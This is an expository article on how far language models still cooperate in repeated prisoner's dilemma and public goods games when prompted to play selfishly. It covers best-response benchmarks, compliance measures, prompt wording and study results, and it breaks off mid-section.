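# Residual cooperation when language models are told to play selfishly in repeated matrix games

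## Repeated dilemmas and the language models that play them

Residual cooperation is the cooperation a language model still shows in a game after being instructed to look after itself, beyond what a player following that instruction would choose. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the prompt is the text an experimenter gives it. Since 2023, researchers have had these models play games from experimental economics, in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. In some of these studies, they add a selfish instruction to the prompt (to care about its own gain) or a competitive one (to beat the other player, so that the difference in payoffs matters). They then run many rounds and count how often the model cooperates anyway.

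Many repeated dilemmas are matrix games, meaning that their payoffs fit in a small table. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player example. The public goods game extends the same conflict between individual and collective interest to a group.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story of two arrested accomplices. Two players move at the same time and cannot talk. Each can cooperate, which is better for the pair, or defect, which is better for that player in that round. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the other gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's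 dilemma when T > R > P > S.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the table looks like this (the row player's points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

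Work on repeated play usually adds a second condition, 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every time. With the payoffs in the table above, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The condition also makes constant cooperation the best joint outcome, so a simple count of cooperative moves is a meaningful measure.

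### The public goods game

Here each of n players starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides the result equally among all players, whether or not they paid in. Player i therefore ends the round with

payoffᵢ = e − cᵢ + (r / n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Each unit a player contributes returns r/n to that player and r to the group in total. When r is between 1 and n, contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

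Take three players who can each contribute 10 or nothing, with a multiplier of 2. A lone contributor turns 10 into a pot of 20, gets a third of it back, and is down 3.33. If all three contribute, the pot comes to 60, each receives 20, and each is up 10. The full set of gains and losses for one player is:

| Others who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from keeping the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.33 | 0 |
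| One | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Two | 10 | 13.33 |

The right-hand column is always 3.33 higher, so a player who cooperates gives up 3.33 whatever anyone else does.

In some versions a player can contribute any amount, so players can cooperate to different degrees. In one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is in a group of four with 20 dollars, and every player receives half of the total contributed. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to the giver and two dollars to the group as a whole.

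### What repetition changes

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice, because the other player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose the other player cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, a player who always defects scores 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14, while a player who always cooperates scores 30. Compared with cooperating, always defecting gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in each of the other nine.

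Later rounds matter more when they are more likely to be played. Theorists often give the game a fixed probability p of continuing after each round. Under a rule called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects for good. Against this rule, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − p) points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + p/(1 − p). Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when p is at least one half.

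In theory, a known last round removes the incentive to cooperate. In the final round, neither player's choice can affect later play, so both defect. In the round before it, both know that they will defect in the final round whatever they do now, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, leaves mutual defection in every round as the only pair of plans from which neither player would want to depart at any point in the game.

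The argument for defecting in every round rests on demanding assumptions. Each player must be rational, must be sure that the other is rational and equally sure of them, and must go on believing this even after watching the other cooperate for many rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a slight chance that the other player will do something other than defect can make it rational to cooperate often. People do not follow the argument closely either. Until the last few rounds, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no set end. Cooperation in a ten-round game therefore does not by itself show that a player has neglected its own interest, and a selfish player's best choice depends on whom it is playing.

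Four rules appear throughout the literature, both as opponents for a model and as benchmarks for describing its play. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the other player's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned R or T and switches otherwise, so it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round.

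Tit-for-tat became famous after winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod credited its success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and easy to read. In a rerun some twenty years later under nearly the same conditions, however, it came fourteenth out of fifty. It also handles mistakes badly, since one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players leads them to take turns defecting. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from the same accident within two rounds. Against a player that always defects, however, win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperating every second round and loses out each time.

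### How a model plays

The model receives everything about the game as text. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) uses a prompt with three parts. The first gives the two actions, the four payoffs in plain sentences (with the same 5-3-1-0 values as above), the length of 100 rounds, and a reminder that a player's objective is to get as many points as possible "in the long run". The second is a log of recent rounds with running totals. The third asks for one action and a reason, in a fixed format so that a script can extract the action. The script then looks up the points, adds the round to the log and sends the whole prompt again. The log is the only information the model has about earlier rounds.

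Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, replaced the names of the two actions with the letters F and J so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the model's choice. They asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. They also dropped several smaller models that picked the first option listed more than 95% of the time, whichever option it was. A scoring script would still have classed those models as cooperators or defectors, even though they were choosing by position.

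Some groups now share software for running these games. FAIRGAME, the framework used in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), reads the payoffs, number of rounds, model and prompt language from a configuration file, fills in a prompt template, runs the game and logs every round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends it to a three-player public goods game. Each prompt in that game includes worked payoff examples and the full history of all three players. The opponent can be another model, a second copy of the same model (self-play), or a scripted player whose rule the experimenter sets in advance (a fixed opponent).

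### Why training might leave a cooperative default

A model's default is how it plays when the prompt gives the rules but does not tell it what disposition to adopt. There are reasons to expect this default to lean towards cooperation. After its initial training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. They usually also add preference training, in which people or other models compare alternative answers and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

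Either step can affect how a model plays a matrix game, even if the training included no such games. If raters favour considerate answers, a model may also be considerate in a game where doing so loses it points. Akata and colleagues note that developers generally train current models to be "benevolent assistants". But the same training also teaches a model to do what the prompt asks, and these two habits conflict when the prompt tells it to play selfishly.

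This explanation is plausible but not established. A direct test would have the same model play the same game before and after each stage of training. The early experiments do not do this, and their results only partly fit the explanation.

### Early findings on uninstructed play

Fontana and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They assigned no persona, which is a short description of the kind of player the model is. But they did remind the models about points, so they did not measure purely default behavior. The opponent cooperated at random with a set probability, which the team varied from 0 to 1. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability.

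Llama 2 almost never cooperated when the opponent's cooperation rate was 40% or lower, but became much more cooperative as that rate passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with mostly hostile opponents, and did not reach full cooperation with an opponent that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent that ever defected, but almost all the time with one that never did. Grim trigger would produce Llama 3's pattern. An opponent who cooperates 90% of the time first defects, on average, in round ten, and a grim-trigger player then defects for the remaining 90 rounds. Grim trigger was also the rule that best matched Llama 3's play at every setting.

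The team compared the models with people in earlier experiments and judged Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative. Cooperating also lowered the models' scores. A random opponent does not react to anything, so defecting earns more in every round, and a model that cooperates with an opponent who always cooperates gives up 2 points each time. The models could not know at the start that their opponent was random, so it is hard to say how much of their cooperation was generosity and how much was reasonable caution.

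A model can answer questions about a game's rules correctly and still cooperate for reasons that have little to do with its disposition. Facing an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. When the prompt included the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and did so fully after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspect a bias toward positive-sounding options combined with difficulty processing long prompts. They also tested the models on the rules, the history and the score, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did much worse with an earlier prompt that lacked running totals, because it had to add up the points itself.

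The other early result suggests the opposite. The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play each other and simple scripted strategies, and the journal version by Akata and colleagues added Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their prisoner's dilemma ran for ten rounds with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but against an opponent that defected only in the first round, it never cooperated again.

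The team reordered the options, changed the labels and replaced points with dollars or coins, and joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. GPT-4 defected in every round when told outright that its opponent would defect only once, but it began to cooperate again when told that the opponent sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4 seems to have followed a grudge-like rule rather than worked out where its interest lay. Its play could look like careful calculation because, as the team acknowledges, constant defection is the equilibrium in a game of known length. But GPT-4 did not change its play in the final round, where backward induction starts, or when the team varied the probability that the game would continue. Adding one sentence about mistakes to the prompt was enough to loosen the rule, which is a first sign of how much a prompt's wording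 can affect play.

All of these models are now several generations old, and current families still differ widely in how they play when given no disposition. A selfish instruction therefore acts on different defaults in different models. In models that cooperate by default, how fully does the instruction override that default? How much does this vary between models? And do models follow a selfish instruction less faithfully than a cooperative one when both could shift play equally far from the default?

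## What following a selfish instruction would look like

Cooperating in a repeated game can increase a player's own total payoff, so a model's cooperation rate under a selfish instruction shows little on its own about how well the model followed it. The rate has to be compared with that of a player who followed the instruction perfectly, in the same game and against the same opponent.

### Three possible targets

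An experimenter who asks for selfish play might want the model to maximise its own total, to maximise its lead over the other player, or simply to defect in every round. All three goals require defection in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, since defecting raises both the model's score and its lead whatever the other player does, but they can require different moves when the game is repeated.

Under a selfish instruction, the model's goal is to maximize its own total score. Under a competitive instruction, the goal is to maximize its lead over the other player. "Always defect" is a rule for choosing moves rather than a goal. An experimenter who counts every cooperative move as a failure to be selfish has in effect adopted that rule, and will mark a model down for cooperating even when cooperation raises its total.

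### Six rounds against four opponents

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be selfish against fixed opponents, using the payoffs T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0. If a game with these payoffs lasts six rounds, and the player knows this and the opponent's rule, the best response is the plan that earns the player the most against that rule.

Defecting earns 7 a round instead of 5 against an opponent that always cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 against one that always defects. Neither opponent reacts to what the other player does, so constant defection is best against both.

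Tit-for-tat does react to defection, except in the last round, when it has no next move. If it opens with cooperation, a player who cooperates five times and then defects in the last round earns 5 × 5 + 7 = 32. A player who defects throughout earns 7 once and 3 five times, for a total of 22. Starting to defect just one round before the last reduces the earnings from the final two rounds from 5 + 7 = 12 to 7 + 3 = 10.

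Some versions of tit-for-tat open with defection. Against these, a player who cooperates in round one earns nothing that round, but tit-for-tat copies the move in round two. The player then earns 5 points in each of four rounds by cooperating and 7 in the last by defecting, for a total of 27, compared with 18 for constant defection.

| Opponent | Best response | Points | Points from constant defection | Cooperation rate of best response |
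|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect throughout | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Always defects | Defect throughout | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | Cooperate five times, then defect | 32 | 22 | 5/6 |
| Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | Cooperate five times, then defect | 27 | 18 | 5/6 |

If a perfectly selfish player knew its opponents, it would therefore cooperate in 10 of 24 rounds, an average of 0.417. If an experimenter reported only that average, many readers would mistake it for persistent kindness.

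When the game has no known end, the player no longer defects in a last round, and the average rises to 0.5, provided the game is likely enough to continue. Against the tit-for-tat that opens with cooperation, the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, and cooperating is at least as good as defecting once p, the chance of another round, reaches 0.5. Against the tit-for-tat that opens with defection, p must be at least 0.6, because cooperating earns nothing in the first round and 5p/(1 − p) in total, while defecting earns 3/(1 − p).

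People fall well short of this standard, even in a simpler version of the problem. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play games of uncertain length against a computer and told them it followed grim trigger. Given the payoffs, a player should cooperate throughout if the chance of another round is above 0.5 and defect throughout if it is below. Only 1 to 3% of participants did so in every game. Depending on the group, 40 to 54% cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the game and cooperating could only lose them money. Generosity is an unlikely explanation, since they were playing a machine. A model that cooperates more than the best response does may likewise be making a mistake, whatever its attitude to the other player.

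### Playing for the lead

With these payoffs, a round in which both players make the same move leaves the lead unchanged, and a lone defector gains 7 points on the other player. The lead at the end is therefore

lead = 7 × (opponent's cooperative moves − own cooperative moves)

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, show that in every symmetric two-player game with two actions, the lead splits into one term for each player. They use this to prove that nobody can finish more than one round's payoff gap ahead of tit-for-tat, however long the game. Each of tit-for-tat's moves after the first copies the player's previous move, so everything in the sum above cancels except the terms for tit-for-tat's opening move and the player's last one.

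Cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last beats the tit-for-tat opponent that opens with cooperation by 32 to 25. Constant defection beats it by 22 to 15, which is the same lead of 7. Against the tit-for-tat opponent that opens with defection, both plans end in a tie, at 27 each with the first plan and 18 each with constant defection. Constant defection also gives the largest possible lead over the unconditional cooperator (42 to 0) and avoids falling behind the unconditional defector. A player who wants to maximise the lead therefore never does worse by always defecting against any of the four opponents.

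Constant defection can gain a smaller lead than defecting in only some rounds when the opponent is more forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, and Duersch and colleagues note that it falls outside the class of rules their proof covers. Over six rounds against tit-for-two-tats, constant defection gains a lead of 14, while defecting in rounds one, three, five and six gains a lead of 28.

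A lead-maximising player can therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat without reducing its lead, as long as it defects in the final round. If the end is uncertain, each cooperative move risks losing the 7 points, so constant defection is strictly better. A competitive instruction gives a cleaner test than a selfish one because, against these opponents, an experimenter can use a benchmark of zero cooperation whatever the model knew about them.

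### When the opponent's rule is unknown

Models usually have to find out how their opponent plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, for example, the prompt never includes the other agent's persona, so a player can learn about it only from that agent's moves, from round two at the earliest.

Suppose a selfish player knows that it is equally likely to face any of the four opponents above, but not which one it faces. The best it can average is 26.5 points a game, compared with 29.75 if it knew the opponent. Always defecting averages 25, only 1.5 points below the best it can do without knowing. Cooperating in the first five rounds, whatever the opponent does, averages 23.5.

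One plan that reaches 26.5 starts by cooperating. If the opponent also cooperated in round one, the player defects in rounds two and three. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating, so the player keeps defecting. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round three, so the player then cooperates twice and defects at the end. If the opponent defected in round one, the player defects in round two and checks whether the opponent copied the player's round-one cooperation. If so, the player cooperates until the last round; otherwise, it never cooperates again.

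Several other plans do equally well, including some that open with defection. Their average cooperation rates range from 7/24 to 13/24, or about 0.29 to 0.54. Flawless selfish play could produce any of these rates, so the single figure of 0.417 is less definite than it looks.

Defecting to test an opponent can also lose points, depending on who the opponent is. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test games for artificial agents, includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the partner may be a cooperator or a defector, and recommends cooperating until the partner defects. A single test defection loses nothing against an unconditional cooperator, but against tit-for-tat it can set off alternating defections and lose several points.

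A selfish player has even more reason to cooperate when the opponent might be a reasoning player instead of a script. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses a game of known length in which one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is rational, defecting would reveal this and both would then defect for the rest of the game, so that player does better by acting like tit-for-tat until the end is near. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of that small chance and not on the length of the game, so two selfish players would cooperate for most of a long game.

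Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible between self-interested players.

Self-play is therefore a poor test for residual cooperation. When two copies of a model told to play selfishly cooperate for eight rounds out of ten, they may be failing to follow the instruction, or they may be cooperating because it raises their own payoffs.

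### Measures of compliance

The raw rate is the number of cooperative moves divided by the total number of moves. It is the easiest figure to report and compare, but it depends on the opponent and sometimes on the software. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the script gives the model one retry if it cannot read a valid action in the reply, then records a defection. A model that cooperated in every readable reply would therefore have a raw rate of 0.9 if one reply in ten stayed unreadable. Excluding unreadable replies avoids this error but can introduce another if the model refuses to answer more often when told to be ruthless.

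The excess over the best response is the model's raw cooperation rate minus the rate at which a perfectly selfish player would have cooperated against the same opponent. This measure comes closest to the definition of residual cooperation. A negative value means that the model defected where cooperation would have earned it more.

The excess should be calculated separately for each opponent, because an average across opponents can hide poor play. For example, a model that always cooperated with the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector, and always defected against both versions of tit-for-tat, would do badly against all four. Yet its average cooperation rate would be 0.5, only 0.083 above the selfish benchmark. The poor play would be clear from its score, which would be 70 of the 119 points available over the four games.

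The persona effect is the cooperation rate under a cooperative persona minus the rate under a selfish one. It is convenient for comparing models because it requires neither a default rate nor a calculation of best play. But it does not separate the effects of the two personas. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 give an effect of 0.6 whether the default was 0.85, so that the selfish persona caused nearly all of the change, or 0.35, so that the cooperative persona did. A negative effect, or reversal, indicates at least that the model is not simply complying with the personas.

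The compliance share brings in the default. Let b be the default cooperation rate and x the rate under the instruction. Then

selfish share = (b − x) / b

cooperative share = (x − b) / (1 − b)

Each formula divides how far the model moved by how far it could have moved. A share of 1 means it went all the way to always defecting or always cooperating, 0 means it did not move, and a negative value means it moved the wrong way.

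*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) traces one of these formulas to the entomologist W. S. Abbott, who proposed it in 1925 to measure how well insect sprays work. In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps recommended both for medicine, one for treatments that lower a risk and the other for exposures that raise it. In her polio vaccine example, the relative fall in cases equals the proportion of people protected among those who would otherwise have caught polio, as long as the vaccine never causes the disease. Similarly, the selfish share can be read as the proportion of moves, among those that would have been cooperative by default, that the instruction turned into defections.

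That reading holds only if the instruction never turns a defection into cooperation, which can easily happen in a repeated game. A model that defects too much by default might cooperate more once told to play selfishly, because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation. Moves also depend on earlier moves, so one changed decision in round two can change the next four.

A more serious limit is that the selfish share measures movement towards always defecting, which is not the best response to tit-for-tat. Suppose a model cooperates with tit-for-tat in 90% of rounds by default. When told to be selfish, it plays the best response and cooperates in five rounds out of six. Its selfish share is 0.07, about as low as if it had ignored the instruction. The share measures selfish compliance only where constant defection is the best response, such as against an opponent that ignores the player's moves.

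### Which instruction does a model follow better?

Testing whether models follow selfish instructions less faithfully than cooperative ones requires a measure of asymmetry. The natural candidate is the cooperative share minus the selfish share, where a positive value means that the model went a larger part of the way from its default to full compliance when told to cooperate. The conclusion can depend on this choice. If a model cooperates 80% of the time by default, 30% under a selfish instruction and 95% under a cooperative one, the selfish instruction changes its cooperation rate more (50 percentage points versus 15), but the cooperative instruction produces a larger share of the possible change (75% versus 62.5%).

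| Measure | Selfish instruction | Cooperative instruction | Followed better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the default | 0.50 | 0.15 | Selfish |
| Compliance share | 0.625 | 0.75 | Cooperative |
| Distance left to the extreme | 0.30 | 0.05 | Cooperative |

The selfish instruction produced more than three times as much change, but it also had four times as much room for change. Both the raw change and the share of available room are valid measures. The raw change shows how much difference a prompt makes in practice, while the share adjusts for where the model started.

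An established measure of how far prompts can move a model uses the plain change. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put statements of principle in the prompt and then asked yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and ethics. Their index divides the shift by the whole distance between the two extremes, rather than by the room left in one direction. For a single cooperation rate, it would reduce to b − x or x − b. By this index, the models generally moved further in the negative direction. With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters moved by an average of 0.56 towards the negative pole and 0.22 towards the positive. Miehling and colleagues note that some defaults were already near one end of the scale, which left little room to move further that way. Their result therefore doesn't show whether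 the models resisted positive instructions or had mostly complied before receiving them. Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to how models play games.

Dividing by the available room deals with this problem but makes the measure unreliable near the ends of the scale. Education researchers know the cooperative formula as the normalised gain, which compares a student's improvement with the improvement still possible. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) faults it for ranging from minus infinity to 1 and for being undefined when a student starts with a perfect score. The selfish share is likewise undefined for a model that never cooperates by default, and it is erratic for one that rarely does. If a model cooperates in 2 of 100 default rounds, a single cooperative move under the selfish instruction gives a share of 0.5, and three give −0.5.

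Noise in the measured default, b, also distorts the asymmetry directly, because both shares use the same b. If b comes out too high by chance, the selfish share rises and the cooperative share falls. Suppose the true default is 0.90, and the model cooperates at 0.30 under the selfish instruction and 0.96 under the cooperative one. The selfish share should then be 0.67 and the cooperative share 0.60. If the experimenter measures the default as 0.87, the shares become 0.66 and 0.69, so the cooperative share is now the larger one. If the measured default is 0.93, they become 0.68 and 0.43. An error of three points in the default therefore changes the selfish share by about one point and the cooperative share by up to 17.

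Comparing shares between models requires a further assumption. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) sets out conditions under which such measures stay stable across groups with different starting rates. Roughly, whatever makes a person respond to a treatment must be unrelated to that person's starting risk. For language models, the equivalent would be that an instruction is as likely to flip a cooperative move in a model that rarely cooperates as in one that nearly always does. I see no reason to expect that, so a gap in shares between two models with very different defaults is weak evidence about their obedience. Reporting b and both values of x alongside the shares at least lets readers check such comparisons.

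### The most telling observations

Individual moves against an unconditional cooperator show residual cooperation more clearly than any average. A selfish player should exploit such an opponent, while a merely reciprocal one would keep cooperating. Early cooperation is consistent with selfish play because the player does not yet know its opponent's strategy. But once the player has tested a defection and the opponent has not retaliated, each further cooperative move loses 2 points with no benefit in return.

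Language models can draw this inference. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model through thirty-round games against fixed opponents. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, it estimates which opponent the model believes it faces and how likely the model is to defect. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, the model's probability of defecting surged in round 14, once it had settled on the right opponent. A model that keeps cooperating may never have identified its opponent as an unconditional cooperator, or it may have done so and cooperated anyway. Only the second would be residual cooperation in an interesting sense, and a test defection followed by a return to cooperation is a good sign of it.

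Against an unconditional defector, a player who cooperates gives up 3 points a round and gets nothing in return. Cooperating a few times early on may be reasonable, in case the opponent is a tit-for-tat player that opened with defection. Persistent cooperation serves none of the three targets and suggests generosity, confusion or a failure to track the history. Defection here is much weaker evidence about whether the model is following the instruction, because a model with no selfish instruction will often stop cooperating with such an opponent too, as Llama 2 did at first.

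In the last round of a game of known length, defecting is the best move under all three targets, whatever the opponent does. Compared with cooperating, it earns 2 points more if the other player cooperates and 3 more if the other player defects, and it improves the player's lead by 7 in either case. Human players cooperate in about 10 to 20% of final rounds, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games through round nine and in none in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 99 to 100% of the time at the start and still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds.

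Gemini's sudden drop is what the best response to tit-for-tat would produce, so its high cooperation before the drop is not evidence of kindness. Opus gave up points that it could not recover in a later round. For that to count as residual cooperation, the experimenter would have to tell the model in the prompt to play for itself and check that it could track which round it was in. The stakes are also low. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that the extra gain from defecting in the last round may not be worth the effort of keeping count. In the six-round game above, a player who forgets to defect at the end still earns 30 of the 32 points available.

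## How the instruction is worded

Researchers tell models to play selfishly in four main ways: they name a trait, describe a character, state an objective, or order particular moves. The more the wording leaves open to interpretation, the harder it is to tell from a cooperative move whether the model obeyed.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What the model must work out | What continued cooperation might show |
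|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | "You are selfish." | What selfishness means in this game | A different reading of the word, or a failure to adopt it |
| Portrait | A car salesman who always thinks of his own pocket | Which parts of the character matter here | Any of the above, or attention to another part of the portrait |
| Objective | Maximise your own points | How to reach the goal | Caution about the opponent, a miscalculation, or a failure to adopt the goal |
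| Order | Defect in every round | Almost nothing | Disobedience, or a reply that the script misread |

### Traits and portraits

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses the shortest kind of trait prompt. The baseline is "You are a decision maker", and the other versions insert "selfish" or "generous" before "decision maker", so any systematic difference in play must come from that one word. The model still has to decide what a selfish player would do. When dividing $100 with someone who has no say, a selfish player obviously keeps everything. In a repeated dilemma, a selfish player might take the 5 points now or cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent for a larger total. Both are fair readings of "selfish", so a trait prompt tests how the model interprets the word as well as whether it obeys.

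A character portrait gives the model even more to interpret. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 of them, each with a name, an age and a short life story. Their selfish character, Pedro, is a friendly car salesman in Lisbon who is used to gaining more from a deal than the customer does. If a model playing Pedro cooperates, it may be ignoring the portrait, or it may be playing a salesman who keeps his customers happy. Phelps and Russell also used short portraits with GPT-3.5.

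### Objectives and orders

An objective gives the model a goal without specifying how to reach it, so the same objective can be paired with different styles of play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write programs that play for them, and the opponent can read the code. Three of the prompts share the sentence "Your objective is to maximize your final score." One adds that the model should defend its score, another that it should cooperate whenever possible, and the third that it may deceive its opponent.

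A model's explanations for its moves can help show how it understood its instruction. *CoopEval* (2026) uses a second language model to sort players' explanations into categories, including separate categories for seeking the highest personal payoff and trying to beat the other player. A tester could use these categories to check whether a model interpreted an instruction to play selfishly as an instruction to compete. An explanation may not reflect what produced the move, so it is only supporting evidence.

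Telling a model which moves to make is closest to a pure test of obedience. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt to play tit-for-tat and "follow this strategy exactly, every round!" The game involves messages and a division of coins, so the prompt also defines cooperating (being honest and giving the coins to whoever values them more) and defecting. An order to defect is a good control. If a model defects when ordered to but cooperates when told it is selfish, it is able and willing to defect, so the difference must come from how it responds to being told it is selfish.

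### Conflicts inside one prompt

The rules in the prompt often include an objective separate from the persona. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, each player's objective under the rules is to minimise its own total penalty, and a separate line reads either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The selfish line is consistent with that objective, while the cooperative line conflicts with it whenever defecting would lower the player's penalty.

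This affects comparisons of how faithfully models follow the two instructions. A model that ignored the persona line and only minimised its penalty would appear to follow the selfish persona and disobey the cooperative one. For a fair comparison, the rules should state the payoffs without giving the player a goal.

Other conflicts are easier to miss. The Arabic and Chinese versions of the same prompt list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. The story is also set in a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect could be helping either the partner or the police. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tells models to maximise their points over 100 rounds, but also casts them as a human "with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". A model that cooperates too much under this prompt may be playing that human well.

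### Finding a neutral condition

To measure what an instruction changed, a tester needs to know how the model plays without it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a tester can misjudge this default. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every copy puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the final total is below 120, all the players face a set probability of losing whatever they have kept. When that probability is zero, contributing leaves the giver with less and helps nobody, because players never get the fund back.

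The standard prompt included moral language (the group "must" reach its target to avoid a "disaster") but no goal for the player. The team first replaced this language with plain wording, then added a sentence telling the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. With no risk of loss, the average player contributed the following amounts out of 40:

| Model | Standard prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish objective |
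|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the moral language made little difference, but Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing once the prompt stated the objective. Neither model had been told to play selfishly before then, so their earlier contributions were not a refusal to do so. Grok still contributed almost everything even though nobody benefited, so kindness cannot explain its contributions.

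The team tried only one phrasing of the objective and did not test a group objective. A group objective would also have favoured contributing nothing at zero risk, so the improvement may have come from having a clear goal rather than from the goal being selfish. The selfish objective also had less effect once there was a risk of loss. At a 10% risk, Claude and Gemini again contributed about 20 units each, although keeping all 40 would have been worth 36 on average. A strongly risk-averse player might do the same.

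"You are a helpful assistant" is not a neutral prompt, because "helpful" is itself a cooperative trait. The model also has to decide whether to help the person who wrote the prompt or the other player. Leon and colleagues describe an experiment by Polignano and colleagues (2024), who gave an Italian-language model no system prompt, a neutral assistant prompt, a safety prompt or a role such as a pirate. The model's answers and its accuracy in mathematics both changed markedly between prompts.

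No single baseline prompt is certain to be neutral, even one like "You are a decision maker" that avoids the word "helpful". *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) compares its standard prompt with a minimal version and with one that leaves out the player's tendency to cooperate, and the effect of these changes differs between models. Using two or more baselines shows how much a model's default behavior depends on wording.

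### An audit of prompt format

If a selfish instruction has a stable effect, it should not matter whether the tester writes it as a paragraph or a list. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) and extended the analysis in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs and ran each condition 30 times, both in self-play and against four fixed opponents: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and a random player.

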